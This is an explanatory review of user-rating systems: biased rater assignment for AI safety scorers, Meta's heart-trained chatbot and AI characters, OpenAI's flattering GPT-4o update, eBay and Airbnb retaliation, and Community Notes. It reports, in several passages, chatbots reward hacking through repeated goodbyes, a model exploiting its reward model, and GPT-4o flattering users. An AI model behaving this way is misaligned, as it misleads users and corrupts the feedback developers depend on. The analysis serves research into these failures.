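The swap works because Alice and Bob are strict about different subjects. If Alice called 70% of answers unsafe on every subject and Bob called 30% unsafe, the total would be 1.0 with or without the swap. As long as everyone's workload is fixed, the organiser gains nothing from a rater who is equally harsh on every subject.

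On a larger scale, a computer does the swapping. It first predicts each person's judgement of each new answer, using the average rater's view and how that person differed from the average on similar material. It then chooses the assignment that makes this total as large as possible:

sum over all chosen pairs of (predicted chance that person i calls answer p unsafe)

Each person must keep the same number of tasks, and each answer must keep the same number of raters from each group. The organiser chooses raters without seeing their new judgements. Their real judgements then train a *scorer*, a model that predicts whether new answers are unsafe and is not given the raters' identities.

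Liu and colleagues tested this on recorded safety judgements by 104 people on 350 chatbot conversations. They used 100 conversations as the history of past judgements and 146 for the final test. For the remaining 104, each person judged three conversations and each conversation got three judgements, with a fixed gender balance. They compared steered assignments with assignments that ignored past judgements.

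In one random split of the conversations, the steered scorer flagged 72.4% of the test conversations as unsafe, compared with an average of 15.6% under two neutral assignments. In another split, the share rose from 0% to 5.0%. The first increase is surprisingly large, because steering raised the number of "unsafe" judgements in the training data only from about 110 to 137 out of 312. The scorer flags a conversation when it estimates the chance of an unsafe judgement at above one half, so slightly higher estimates for many borderline conversations can cause many more to be flagged.

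The neutral scorers were an unreliable baseline. In the first split, one flagged nothing and the other flagged about 31%, so chance alone can change the result a lot when each conversation has three judgements. The steered scorer in that split wrongly flagged 66% of the safe conversations but missed only 5% of the unsafe ones, while the neutral scorers missed 100% and 40%. In the second split, both neutral scorers flagged nothing, while the steered one caught about 15% of the unsafe conversations. The rise to 5% is also statistically fragile, because one of the researchers' own tests doesn't rule out chance.

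Liu and colleagues got a better estimate of the loss of accuracy from a larger dataset with 144 raters. They measured how often a scorer ranks a randomly chosen unsafe conversation above a randomly chosen safe one. Steering lowered this rate by about six percentage points with a smaller training set and five with a larger one. Its effect on flags was less consistent. With the larger training set, the share of flags under steering was 5.5 points lower than under the two original neutral assignments but 6.1 points higher than under six others.

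Two controls show that the effect depended on the organiser's knowledge of individual raters. In the first, the computer planned the schedule with each person's history swapped for someone else's, and in the split with the large jump, the scorer then flagged only about 1% of conversations. The second used a different dataset, in which 48 people rated the danger in short driving videos. Steering for high and for low ratings produced scorers that differed by 7.0 points out of 100. This gap disappeared when the researchers kept each person's past ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to. The organiser also needs many past judgements from each person. With only 10 per person instead of 100, the 57-point jump in flags shrank to 8 points.

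A partial remedy is to fix some of the assignments in advance. On the driving videos, a rule that ignored past ratings set half of the schedule, and the organiser filled in the rest. The gap between the two scorers fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and with a second type of scorer it fell from 9.0 to 3.5. No ratings were lost. Liu and colleagues haven't reported the same test on chatbot conversations. Another rule they tried, which fixed how many items of each type a person could judge, narrowed the gap for videos but gave no clear benefit for conversations.

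Tests that flag individual raters can't catch this kind of steering, because no rater has done anything wrong. An auditor would need to know which raters judged which answers and how the organiser assigned them. The same distortion might also arise by accident, for example if a company sends medical answers to the raters who know most about medicine and those raters happen to score them more strictly.

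### From small experiments to products

None of this work shows that distorted ratings have changed a commercial assistant. Hillel and colleagues trained small models on simulated votes, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not train a model, and Liu and colleagues replayed old judgements but did not use the scorer to train an assistant. Companies also mix user ratings with other data, in proportions that outsiders rarely know. Distorted ratings could still affect an assistant, since OpenAI has said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training and Meta has trained on heart reactions.

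*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes in unusual detail a service, built on Llama 3.1, for chatting with AI characters. Its developers trained 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. They built models to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. A malicious vote would therefore have had less influence than in the laboratory. Before each release, people compared the new version with the old one. The developers then typically gave the new version to 10% of users for a week.

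The developers' twelfth version still went wrong. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from the company's own testers. The developers concluded that the assistant had learned to exploit the reward model. People who used the service used it 2.9% less. The developers now treat a large gap between the user and tester figures as a warning, and try to keep the rate at which a new version outscores the previous one below 65%.

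Checks like these can catch a change that affects many conversations. They are much less likely to catch a false claim about a subject few people raise, where a small number of votes would face the least opposition. They also measure whether people keep chatting, and a comforting or flattering assistant might do well on that. A developer could test its defences by casting a few hundred votes for a harmless invented fact in a private copy of its training system, then asking the next version an open question about it.

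## What is lost and gained when AI products leave out negative ratings

The thumbs-down button is the obvious tool for a hostile user, so a developer could protect a product by ignoring thumbs-down ratings. But some bad answers would then score as well as much better ones. Suppose answers A and B each get a thumbs-up from 2% of users, but A gets a thumbs-down from 1% and B from 10%. A score based only on thumbs-up ratings would be the same for both, although ten times as many users disliked B.

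eBay banned sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers because some sellers used it to retaliate against buyers who complained. An AI assistant doesn't rate its users, so they have no such retaliation to fear. For AI developers, the decision whether to leave out negative ratings depends on how many of the complaints are honest.

### When hostile votes outweigh honest complaints

A simple score can include complaints or ignore them:

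score = thumbs-up rate − w × thumbs-down rate

Here w is the weight the developer gives to complaints. With w = 0, only praise counts, and A and B both score 2. With w = 1, A scores 1 and B scores −8.

Hostile users may also press thumbs-down because they dislike the company. If they add five percentage points to both answers' thumbs-down rates, the scores fall to −4 and −13. The company looks bad, but A is still nine points ahead, so the thumbs-down ratings remain useful for choosing between the two answers.

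The comparison goes wrong when hostile users punish A more than B. They might do this if the question is about the company itself, and A treats the company fairly while B doesn't. A's lead is then:

lead = difference in praise + w × (difference in honest complaints − extra hostile complaints)

In this example, the two answers get equal praise, but honest complaints are nine points lower for A. Counting complaints picks A, the better answer, as long as hostile raters add fewer than nine points of extra complaints about it. Above nine points, it picks the wrong answer, and the developer would do better to ignore the thumbs-down and break the tie in praise some other way.

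Few pairs of answers differ by as much as nine points. Suppose instead that A gets praise from 2.2% of users and honest complaints from 1%, while B gets 2% of each. A should win. But if another 1.5% of users give A a thumbs-down out of hostility, B leads by 0.3 points when w = 1. A still leads by 0.2 points if only praise counts, and by 0.1 when w = 0.2. A developer can therefore give complaints less weight without ignoring them. Choosing the weight is hard because honest and hostile thumbs-downs look the same in the data.

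### Meta's experiment with hearts

To help decide whether to train Meta's chatbot on hearts, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Han and colleagues checked how each was related to whether new users were still active in their second week. They adjusted for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day. When a user's first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

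By this measure, a thumbs-down was more informative than a thumbs-up and almost as informative as a heart, so these figures give little reason to leave it out. They also don't show that the people who gave a thumbs-down were rating the answers honestly. Someone who opened the app to give Meta a bad rating and never came back would produce the same correlation as someone who left because the answers were bad.

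Hearts are also very rare. Users put one on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note.

A reward model can't learn from praise alone, because it needs something to contrast the praise with. Han and colleagues used answers that nobody had marked with a heart as the negative examples. They put together a million examples, labelled the 100,000 answers with a heart as 1 and the 900,000 without one as 0, and trained a model to predict the label. An answer that a user hated therefore got the same 0 as one that a user found good but didn't mark. In the example at the start, the complaints about answer B would be indistinguishable from a lack of response.

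This is also why the reward model marked down correct refusals, nearly all of which were labelled 0. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. Adding thumbs-down ratings might not have helped, since users may well give one after a refusal.

The reward model was good at predicting hearts. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the answer with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot also closely matched the changes in hearts when Meta tried those versions on users. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone and style.

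They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart score, and gave each version to random users for at least a million prompts. The helpfulness score in this table comes from the reward model trained on annotators' judgements:

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
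| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts depend on few ratings. At a rate of 0.1%, a million messages bring in about 1,000 hearts, so a 9.7% gain is about 100 extra hearts. With the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 19%. A group could have produced the same gain by placing 100 hearts on one version's answers, although random assignment would make it hard to reach only that version. Leaving out thumbs-down ratings protects a company from angry users, but hearts are so rare that their count is easy to inflate.

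Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a chat. The high-weight version of the chatbot began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", and in one conversation it repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

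Users might press thumbs-down when a chat ends too early, so a reward that counted those ratings might have discouraged the goodbyes. Meta didn't test this. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would again rely on paid annotators for negative judgments.

The extra hearts came mostly from role play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. For a companion app, that might be an improvement. The extra hearts are weaker evidence that the chatbot became better at answering questions, particularly as its helpfulness score fell.

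### Meta's AI characters

For *CharacterFlywheel*, another team at Meta trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the chat within ten minutes, send a heart, press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down or write a comment. The team ended up using only the predictions for continuing the chat and pressing thumbs-up.

The thumbs data had several biases. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor learned to score long answers above useful questions. They tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

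The ratio of praise to complaints also varied a lot between kinds of conversation. Suppose romantic role play gets nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, while requests for images get equal numbers of each. A predictor could give every romantic reply a 90% chance of approval and every image a 50% chance, and be right fairly often without measuring quality. Training on its scores could then reward the character for turning a conversation romantic.

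Leaving out thumbs-down wouldn't obviously fix these problems. The late feedback and the flattery at the end of chats are problems with praise, and Meta's hearts are also concentrated in emotional conversations. It is therefore a little surprising that the developers kept thumbs-up rather than thumbs-down. They explain that the two predictions they kept performed reliably and, in a small study, both agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' choices. This suggests that thumbs-up was easier to use, but it doesn't show that thumbs-down contained nothing useful.

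The failure of the twelfth version, described earlier, made the developers more cautious about training on any of these signals. The assistant had exploited the reward model, so the failure isn't evidence against thumbs-down ratings in particular. The characters' use of emojis also jumped around that time, and the developers had to change their instructions to annotators to reduce it.

Using the predictions only to rank candidate replies limits the damage a misleading signal can do. The system writes several replies to the same message and keeps the best one as a training example if its score is high enough, so the signal can only choose among replies that a model has already written. Training the assistant directly on the signal would keep pushing it towards whatever raised the score.

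Negative judgements still played a large part in the training, but they came from paid annotators, who compared replies and rewrote bad ones. The annotators also always noted whether a reply had refused a harmless request and whether it was a stock phrase. In users' conversations, refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5% over the life of the project.

### OpenAI's flattering update

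OpenAI trained a 2025 update to GPT-4o on negative as well as positive ratings, but the model still flattered users. The update, which Lowe criticised, also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believes that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

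A thumbs-down can catch only the faults that a user notices and dislikes, and someone who has just heard that their bad idea is brilliant may not notice any. Counting thumbs-downs can even increase the reward for flattery. Suppose a user says something false, and the assistant can either correct it or agree. Suppose also that 2% of users give the correction a thumbs-up and 4% give it a thumbs-down, while 3% give agreement a thumbs-up and 1% give it a thumbs-down. Agreement then leads by one percentage point if only thumbs-ups count, and by four if thumbs-downs are subtracted.

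The episode doesn't settle whether Lowe was right to see positive ratings as riskier than negative ones, though. The same update changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and OpenAI hasn't reported how a version trained only on thumbs-up would have behaved. If enough users found the flattery irritating and gave it a thumbs-down, leaving out those ratings might have made ChatGPT flatter users even more.

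OpenAI's update shows a weakness in how companies test these changes. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. The results were good, and OpenAI released the update even though a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well on a test that counts thumbs-up ratings. Meta also measured success in hearts after training for hearts, although it checked helpfulness and safety separately.

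OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether a user returns, can be much harder to model than a reaction to a single answer.

### What written complaints add

A developer who distrusts the thumbs-down button can ask unhappy users what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such complaints help to fix an answer. They had a large model and a small one each rewrite 1,000 replies that users had objected to in real conversations, both with and without seeing the complaint.

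They also planted errors in good answers, making 2,000 faulty versions. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts lost its condition and would delete every account. A model also wrote the complaints for these. The share of problems that the rewriting fixed was:

| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
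| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% |

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For the real conversations, an AI model judged whether the new version had addressed the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's.

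Automated judges often missed the repairs. In the real cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model was worse at judging repairs to errors it couldn't fix on its own. An automated judge may therefore miss the same faults that a developer overlooks by dropping users' complaints.

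The earlier *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) was less encouraging. It also found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, but training on the feedback improved results on only the easier of two benchmarks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automated judges hid the benefit in studies like this one. They may be right, but their own experiments repaired individual answers, which is easier than training an assistant to avoid similar mistakes.

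Even honest complaints don't always point to a fault that matters to other people. In the real conversations, only 48% of complaints called for a change that would help everyone who asked the same question. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and later objected that it should have been vegan. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the problem would affect other users or only the person who gave the rating.

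A written complaint is also harder to fake successfully. The developer can check a claim such as "This command deletes every account" no matter who wrote it, so a hostile user would have to find a real fault or invent one that the developer could disprove. But writing takes effort, so a product that counted only complaints with a reason would lose many honest ones along with the hostile ones.

### How "both are bad" votes enter a ranking

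On voting sites, the closest thing to a thumbs-down is the "both are bad" button. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's rating method, counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie, giving each model half a win. The score therefore doesn't reflect the complaint, because two useless answers have the same effect as two equally excellent ones.

Hostile raters gain little from a "both are bad" button. In the earlier example, a hostile tenth of the voters cut model A's lead from 70 Elo points to 28. If those voters always pressed "both are bad" instead, the lead would fall only to 63, the same as if they had voted at random.

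The rule can also reward a bad answer, because a model's Bradley-Terry score rises when it does better than predicted. Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of beating a strong one. When a voter rejects both answers, the weak model gets half a win instead of the predicted tenth, so its score rises and the strong model's falls.

Other formulas handle these votes separately. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that a formula with its own terms for ties matched real votes more closely than one that counted ties as half-wins. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, also gave "both are bad" votes a meaning of their own. They added an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero, and assumed that:

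P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(strength of A) + e^(strength of B))

If both models have a strength of 0, voters should reject both answers a third of the time. If both have a strength of 2, they should do so about 6% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats these two pairs the same, since the difference in strength is zero in each. With the added term, a model's score reflects whether its answers are acceptable as well as whether they beat the competition. But hostile raters could then do more harm by pressing the button to reject both answers whenever they recognised a model they disliked.

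### Complaints rise even when the model stays the same

A score that includes complaints also depends on the raters' standards, which can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models that anyone can download. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month.

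The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters' standard for an acceptable answer had risen, but when they did choose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often in 2024 as in mid-2023.

The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.9 points a month, so a growing share of new, critical voters can't be the whole explanation. Newcomers also started out harsher the later they arrived, by about 1.3 points for each month. Growing dislike of particular companies is an unlikely explanation, because the names were hidden and the trend appeared across models from many developers.

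Chen and colleagues suggest that people got used to better AI. By August 2024, the average model on the site had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before, 20.6% of the time compared with 19.4%.

The trend remained when the researchers accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and for changes to the website. But they didn't have the text of the prompts or answers, so the questions may have become harder in ways their measures missed. They also identified voters by network address, which doesn't always correspond to one person. The votes can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become quicker to spot mistakes.

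How much this drift affects a ranking depends on the formula. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 60% of the decisive votes, and no votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" votes count as half-wins and rise from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 59 Elo points to 54. Under the formula with an imaginary bad model, the same rise would make two evenly matched models each seem to lose about 88 points, although neither had changed.

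A company that watches its thumbs-down rate could make the same mistake. If the rate climbs over a year because users have come to expect more, the company might blame a bad update or a hostile campaign. Counting only praise probably wouldn't avoid this, since expectations also affect whether users give a heart, but the study didn't test praise for single answers.

Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes had clearly risen for 17 of the 18 fixed models with enough votes. Their correction was fairly simple. For each model, they estimated the month-by-month change from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

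A company could do something similar in its own app by keeping an old version unchanged and giving it to a small random share of users. If thumbs-down ratings rose equally for the old and new versions, the new one probably didn't cause the increase. The comparison would also remove much of the effect of hostile users, as long as they marked both versions down equally. It would fail if those users were angry about the new version itself, for example because it had replaced one they liked. The company would still want to know the uncorrected rate, because users who now expect more are less satisfied even if the assistant is no worse.

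## Retaliation and bans on negative ratings in online marketplaces

When buyers and sellers rate each other, a customer who complains may get a bad rating back. A *retaliatory rating* is a low rating given in return for an earlier rating or other act. Few customers receive one, but the risk deters many others from complaining, so the published scores are too high. eBay and Airbnb both changed their rules because of this.

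### How retaliation silences complaints

In 2006, the buyer and the seller in an eBay deal could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied 700,000 deals from 2006 and 2007. Where both sides left a rating, the results were:

| | Seller's rating positive | Seller's rating neutral, negative or withdrawn |
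|---|---|---|
| Buyer's rating positive | 451,227 | 357 |
| Buyer's rating neutral, negative or withdrawn | 3,239 | 4,924 |

Sellers gave a negative rating in 60% of deals where the buyer gave one, but in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deals where the buyer's rating was positive. That alone doesn't prove retaliation, because a deal that goes wrong can leave both sides unhappy.

The timing is stronger evidence of retaliation, because the order of the ratings shouldn't matter so much if both sides were only reporting the same bad experience. In more than 85% of the deals with two negative ratings, the seller rated second. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had left one first, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

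Sellers had several reasons to retaliate. Some were probably angry. Future buyers could see the retaliation in the seller's history and might hesitate to complain. And since eBay deleted ratings if both sides agreed, a seller who retaliated could offer to withdraw their rating if the buyer did the same. The threat of retaliation worked because eBay combined the ratings people received as buyers and as sellers into one score, and about 65% of traders had been both.

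Retaliation occurred in only about 1% of the deals that both sides rated, but many buyers acted to avoid it. When a buyer left a bad rating and the seller a good one, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to go first. Other unhappy buyers seem to have left no rating. Two thirds of eBay's users had a perfect record, although Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of deals.

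### Hiding ratings or making them one-sided

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two possible remedies. One was to hide both ratings until both sides had rated or a deadline had passed. The other was to keep the public ratings but add a second set that only buyers could give and sellers couldn't trace.

Some other marketplaces already hid ratings. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, buyers gave a bad rating in 18.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the US, though Brazilian sellers or postal services may have been worse. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating barely changed.

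The researchers then ran a trading game with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller decided what quality to deliver after seeing the price. The winner always paid, so sellers had no honest reason to give a buyer a bad rating. Each student played under one of three systems:

| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open ratings plus buyer-only ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
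| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Change in the total value of trade | – | +16% | +27% |

Both alternatives made a good score more trustworthy, but the value of trade rose by a statistically significant amount only when buyers alone could rate. Hiding the ratings discouraged traders from rating, partly because they could no longer leave a positive rating in the hope of getting one back.

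eBay introduced buyer-only ratings in 2007. Buyers could give up to five stars on four aspects of a deal, and sellers saw only averages. Some buyers used the stars to complain in secret. Of those whose stars averaged about one, the lowest possible, 15% still gave the seller a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of the equally unhappy buyers who also complained in public.

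### eBay after May 2008

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating. It said this was because sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did, and buyers were afraid to be honest. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) tracked about 15,000 users from 2006 to 2009 to study the effects of the change.

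Public ratings couldn't show whether sellers had improved, because the ban also changed how freely buyers complained. The share of positive ratings for people who mainly sold fell by about 0.7 percentage points right after the ban, probably because buyers could now safely complain about earlier deals. The share then recovered. The researchers instead measured service using the anonymous star ratings, whose rules had not changed.

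The average star rating rose from 4.71 to 4.76. Most sellers' scores were so close together that this increase was enough to move a seller from roughly the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.09 stars, and the rest gained 0.03. Earlier complaints suggest that many faults were easy to fix. In a sample of 470 negative comments, 43% mentioned poor communication and 38% mentioned an item that never arrived.

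Klein and colleagues had no similar marketplace without the ban to compare with eBay, so something else could have caused part of the rise. They checked several alternative explanations and found, for example, that star ratings had hardly risen before the ban and that buyers did not start leaving fewer of them afterwards.

Researchers disagree about why quality improved. Klein and colleagues found no increase in sellers leaving, and concluded that existing sellers had behaved better. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing market share. Some of the difference may be because Klein and colleagues' sample contained a disproportionate number of large sellers. Both studies found that quality improved once sellers could no longer punish buyers for complaining.

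### Airbnb's simultaneous reveal

Airbnb still let guests and hosts leave negative reviews of each other but changed when those reviews became visible. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested the change in May and June 2014. Reviews had previously appeared immediately, but for a random group they now stayed hidden until both guest and host had written theirs or, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, until two weeks after checkout.

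The new rule led to fewer of the harshest ratings and a larger number of mild complaints. In *Tit for Tat?*, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) attribute a 31% drop in one-star ratings from guests to less retaliation. Reviews with negative text became 12% more common from guests and 17% more common from hosts. The overall effect on scores was small. Five-star reviews fell from 74% to 73% of guests' reviews, and the average rating fell by 0.25%.

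People also reviewed more often, unlike in the trading game. Once the other side had written a review, guests were 39% more likely to add their own within a day, and hosts 74% more likely. They were probably curious, because writing a review on Airbnb was the quickest way to see the other side's.

However, Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the new reviews helped guests avoid bad hosts. The change in scores may have been too small to affect many bookings. Even a successful fix for retaliation can therefore leave a ranking almost unchanged if retaliation wasn't distorting it much.

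### Silence as a complaint

If unhappy customers say nothing, a platform can learn from how many stay silent. Bolton and colleagues mention an experiment on eBay in which sellers who kept an unfair share of the gains from a deal received less feedback than sellers who shared them fairly. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, proposed a score based on this idea:

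score = positive ratings / all deals, including unrated ones

Suppose that 70% of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating and dissatisfied buyers leave no rating. Seller A satisfies 80 buyers out of 100, and seller B satisfies 90. Both have a 100% positive record by the usual measure, but the new score, the share of all sales that receive a positive rating, is 56% for A and 63% for B. Nosko and Tadelis tested the idea by having eBay's search favour sellers with higher scores, and found that buyers who saw those results were more likely to return to eBay.

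Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to some guests who had not left a review if they would write one. Holtz and Fradkin report that the offer raised the rate of reviewing by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, so the guests who had stayed silent were less happy on average. But Fradkin reports in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that guests ended up with worse matches, and that the paid reviews were less closely related to quality than voluntary ones. One possible reason is that people who have to be paid to review don't take much care over it.

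A missing rating is much harder to interpret for an AI assistant, because almost no users leave one. On eBay, where about 70% of traders left ratings, roughly 400 deals per seller would be enough to tell seller A from seller B with reasonable confidence. If only 2% of an assistant's satisfied users pressed thumbs-up, two assistants would score 1.6% and 1.8%, and telling them apart would take about 33,000 conversations each. Differences in what people used them for could easily hide a gap that small. Users can also leave no rating after a correct refusal, as Meta found when training on heart reactions.

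Guilt, as well as fear and laziness, keeps people from complaining. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, 80.7% of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014. Holtz and Fradkin explain that clients feel bad about harming someone's livelihood, and that private ratings haven't risen in the same way.

### Negative votes that spread

Some people respond to a bad rating by rating strangers badly. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied comments on four large news sites. Commenters who got negative votes went on to write more and worse comments, and became more likely to vote against other people. Positive votes had no comparable effect, and commenters who received no votes were the most likely to leave.

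The eBay research doesn't address this argument against negative votes. Hiding who cast a negative vote would stop targeted revenge, but not this kind of spillover. The finding also suggests that some hostile votes on a discussion site have nothing to do with the person who receives them. It matters less for an ordinary AI assistant, which doesn't vote against others after a user gives it a thumbs-down. The developer can also collect the rating without showing it to the assistant.

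### What carries over to AI assistants

eBay's ban doesn't support removing the thumbs-down from an AI product. eBay took negative ratings away from sellers so that customers would feel free to complain, and the customers kept theirs. A developer who ignores thumbs-down ratings would be silencing the group that eBay wanted to hear from.

An assistant usually can't rate its users, so hiding ratings until both sides have rated would achieve nothing. The lack of retaliation also has a drawback, because the threat of retaliation gives malicious customers a reason to hold back. Bolton and colleagues report that some eBay traders complained of buyers who used the threat of a bad rating as blackmail. Someone who dislikes an AI company can press thumbs-down repeatedly without risking a bad rating in return.

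Another eBay rule is more relevant to hostile raters. At first, any eBay user could rate any other. Since 2000, each rating has had to be tied to a specific transaction, so an attacker has to trade with the target first. A thumbs-down is also tied to a specific AI answer, but getting an answer can be free. An AI company could count ratings only from accounts with a history of ordinary use, although this would also exclude honest new users.

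### AI agents that rate each other

Retaliation becomes possible again when AI agents trade or work together and then rate each other. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes a system in which agents give feedback on each other's performance after every task. An agent caught colluding, giving false ratings for strategic gain or faking records of its own work would lose money it had deposited, have its reputation lowered and could be excluded from later tasks. Penalizing dishonest ratings depends on detecting them, which is difficult when the other agent's work might really have been poor.

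There seems to be little evidence so far on whether agents retaliate in practice, though agent marketplaces are new and relevant results may exist. Experiments in which models judge each other don't show whether agents retaliate. In the medical study described earlier, for example, eight models ranked one another's answers, but no model received the others' rankings of its own answers, so none had a ranking to retaliate against.

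An agent can retaliate only if it learns of a bad rating, knows or can guess who gave it, and gets a chance to respond. It also needs a reason, such as instructions to protect its score. Retaliation is a weak threat if the agent that gave the rating can drop a damaged reputation and start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which is about agent markets without persistent identities, cites Bolton and colleagues' work on eBay.

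Simultaneous reveal would be easy to build into an agent marketplace, and agents wouldn't forget to submit their ratings. But it prevents retaliation only within a single deal. Two software agents might trade thousands of times, unlike a guest and a host who may never meet again, so one could use the next deal to punish the other for its last rating.

Publishing only averages, as eBay did with its stars, would hide who gave each rating, but only if agents can't work backwards. If an agent checks its exact average before and after a deal, it can calculate the new rating:

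new rating = (number of ratings now × new average) − (old number × old average)

If an agent's ten ratings average 4.8 and the average falls to 4.45 after the next deal, the agent can work out that the latest partner gave one star (11 × 4.4545 − 10 × 4.8 = 1). Few human sellers on eBay seem to have identified their critics this way, but an agent could do the calculation after every deal. A marketplace could prevent this by updating scores only after a batch of deals with different partners. Other agents would then take longer to learn about a bad partner.

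## Scoring rules that require agreement between opposed groups

eBay and Airbnb changed their rules to protect honest raters from revenge. Those changes do little about a group that votes down everything from the other side. Bridging scores are meant for that problem, and the main live test of them is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write and rate the notes. Meta's platforms also require people who disagreed about past notes to agree on a new one, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

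Since September 2025, AI models have also written Community Notes on X, though only humans rate them. This is a rare case in which politically opposed people score AI-written text in public. A note differs from an assistant's answer because it corrects someone else's post, so a rater may be angry about the correction rather than the AI.

### What each part of the formula absorbs

Raters mark a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by Stanford researchers and X's own Community Notes team, give the formula that predicts each rating:

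predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The overall mean is a baseline that all ratings share. It is about 0.17, well below the actual average rating of 0.61, because the typical rater term and note term are also positive.
- The rater term absorbs generosity. Someone who marks nearly everything down gets a low rater term, so one more negative rating from them lowers a note's score less.
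- The product of the viewpoints absorbs political sympathy. A computer infers both viewpoints from the ratings alone, and in practice they line up with left and right. When they have the same sign, the product is positive and the formula expects a favourable rating.
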